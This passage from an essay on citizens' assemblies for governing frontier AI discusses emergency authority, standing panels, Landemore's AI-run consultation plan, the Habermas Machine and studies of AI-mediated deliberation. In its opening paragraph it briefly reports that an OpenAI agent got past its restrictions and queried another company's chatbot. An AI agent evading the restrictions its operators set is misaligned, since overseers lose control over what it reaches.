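When an assembly sets emergency limits in advance, the next incident rarely matches the one its members had in mind. An assembly that met after the Hugging Face attack might have authorised officials to disconnect agents that break into other organisations' systems. In September an OpenAI agent got past its restrictions but, as far as the press reported, only queried another company's chatbot. Officials would have had to decide whether their authority covered this, and broader wording would have left them more of the power the assembly was supposed to limit. Members could reduce the problem by working through several invented incidents and marking which ones they meant to include.

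Reconvening the panel deals with change more directly. If members met for one weekend every four months, the best models' horizons would have doubled between meetings, and each briefing could concentrate on what had changed. Members would already know what training is and how evaluators work, topics that chatbot users in Meta's 2023 forum found hard to learn. The German-speaking part of Belgium has a permanent council of randomly chosen citizens, which picks the subjects for separate assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. A similar council for AI could decide when events justified recalling a panel, so that neither the companies nor the government controlled the timing.

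A panel that had to last for years would probably lose even more of its members than the Brussels jury on electricity rationing, which lost more than half of those chosen over three sessions. Those who stayed would become less typical of the public as they learned, much as the leading AIDS activists did. Replacing a third of the members each year would help, but organisers would have to teach the newcomers from the beginning.

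### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore wanted a global citizens' assembly but in August 2026 doubted there was time for one. She proposed beginning with an online consultation through the chatbots people already use. AI models would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do, then combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. Participants would then discuss the draft in live online groups run by AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, ideally with referendums, and a final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text. If time ran out, governments and companies would at least have the draft.

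The consultation is feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But the consultation would be fast largely because it leaves out learning. Participants would not hear rival experts or have to defend their views to strangers, so the result would be closer to a very large opinion poll than to an assembly. This matters less for a question like "what do you want AI to do for you?" than for how fast companies should train more powerful models, which was the subject of her September proposal with Tang.

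Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models that combine their answers have leanings of their own. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any country surveyed. Having several models argue with each other would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control them all.

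She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. They did, but the United States Constitution took effect in 1789 and did not guarantee women the vote until 1920, so the precedent offers little reassurance about a plan that has to correct itself before AI changes again. She expects the slower tiers to take over before the draft becomes difficult to change. To make that more likely, organisers could publish the draft with an expiry date and let some of the later assemblies write their own principles before reading it.

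### AI-mediated deliberation

Another way to save time is to have AI do some of the work of deliberation. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts statements (for example, 32) that the whole group might accept. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system treats these predicted rankings as votes to choose the leading drafts. Members vote on those drafts and criticise the winner, and the machine writes a revised version. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

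Tessler and colleagues report that participants endorsed the machine's statements more often than those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided at the end than at the start. After the round of criticism, the machine gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than their share of the group, which some people would consider an advantage. Several of the researchers helped build the machine, but they have published their data.

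Most adults can discuss the voting age without a briefing, but on frontier AI, learning about the subject takes the most time. If an assembly spent two weekends learning, one discussing and one drafting, a tool that wrote the report instantly would save one weekend out of four, but it wouldn't help members understand what evaluators can detect.

The machine might also weaken the members' own reasoning. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, published by DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) compare abilities such as weighing evidence and listening to opponents to muscles that weaken without exercise. They object to automation that removes the effort needed to build these abilities, not to speed itself. They think participants lose almost nothing when transcription, translation and scheduling are automated, but that a machine that works out what the group thinks takes away the activity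 that makes the process deliberation. They hesitate to call the Habermas Machine deliberation at all, because its participants never interact directly.

Their evidence is limited. They cite an experiment in which people who had ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading performed worse once they lost it, but they concede that few deliberation tools have been tested this way. DemocracyNext promotes assemblies, and one co-author runs a company whose software the paper recommends. Still, their worry applies to members' competence during an assembly as well as afterwards. Members who approve a fluent AI-written summary may be unable to explain to a minister why they rejected a longer pause. Researchers could test this by having some tables write their own recommendations while others use AI, then asking each member separately for the reasons behind the recommendations and the best objection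 to them.

Using AI to help run deliberations may also make people less willing to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch 2025) reports a February 2025 experiment in which 1,850 Germans read descriptions of deliberation tasks, such as summarising arguments, and were randomly told that either a person or an AI system would do each one. When AI did the work, people were less willing to join (by about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected the deliberation to be worse (by about 0.22), though both effects were small. Respondents only read descriptions, which may explain why they were less enthusiastic than people who had actually used the Habermas Machine. However, people invited to an assembly would also have only a description to go on when deciding whether to join.

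The penalty was larger among respondents who considered AI risky, and it mostly disappeared among those who saw it as beneficial. That would be a minor problem for an assembly on housing, but in one on frontier AI, the way the event is run would discourage the people most worried about AI from taking part, and the remaining members might accept more risk than the public would. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI in the first invitation and correct for them in the second lottery, if enough worried people replied.

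Organisers could save most of the time without AI mediation. Meta's 2024 forum took six months to produce published results, and most of that delay came after the participants had finished. Faster transcription and analysis would shorten it without reducing what participants learn. The French convention's seven weekends took nearly nine months because organisers spread them out. On consecutive weekends they would have taken about six weeks. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow only about 1.3 times if it doubles every four months.

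Meeting on consecutive weekends would give members less time to read and think between sessions, and experts less time to answer their questions. This schedule would be hardest on parents and people who work at weekends. A government that considered the decision urgent could pay for members' childcare and lost wages, which would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.
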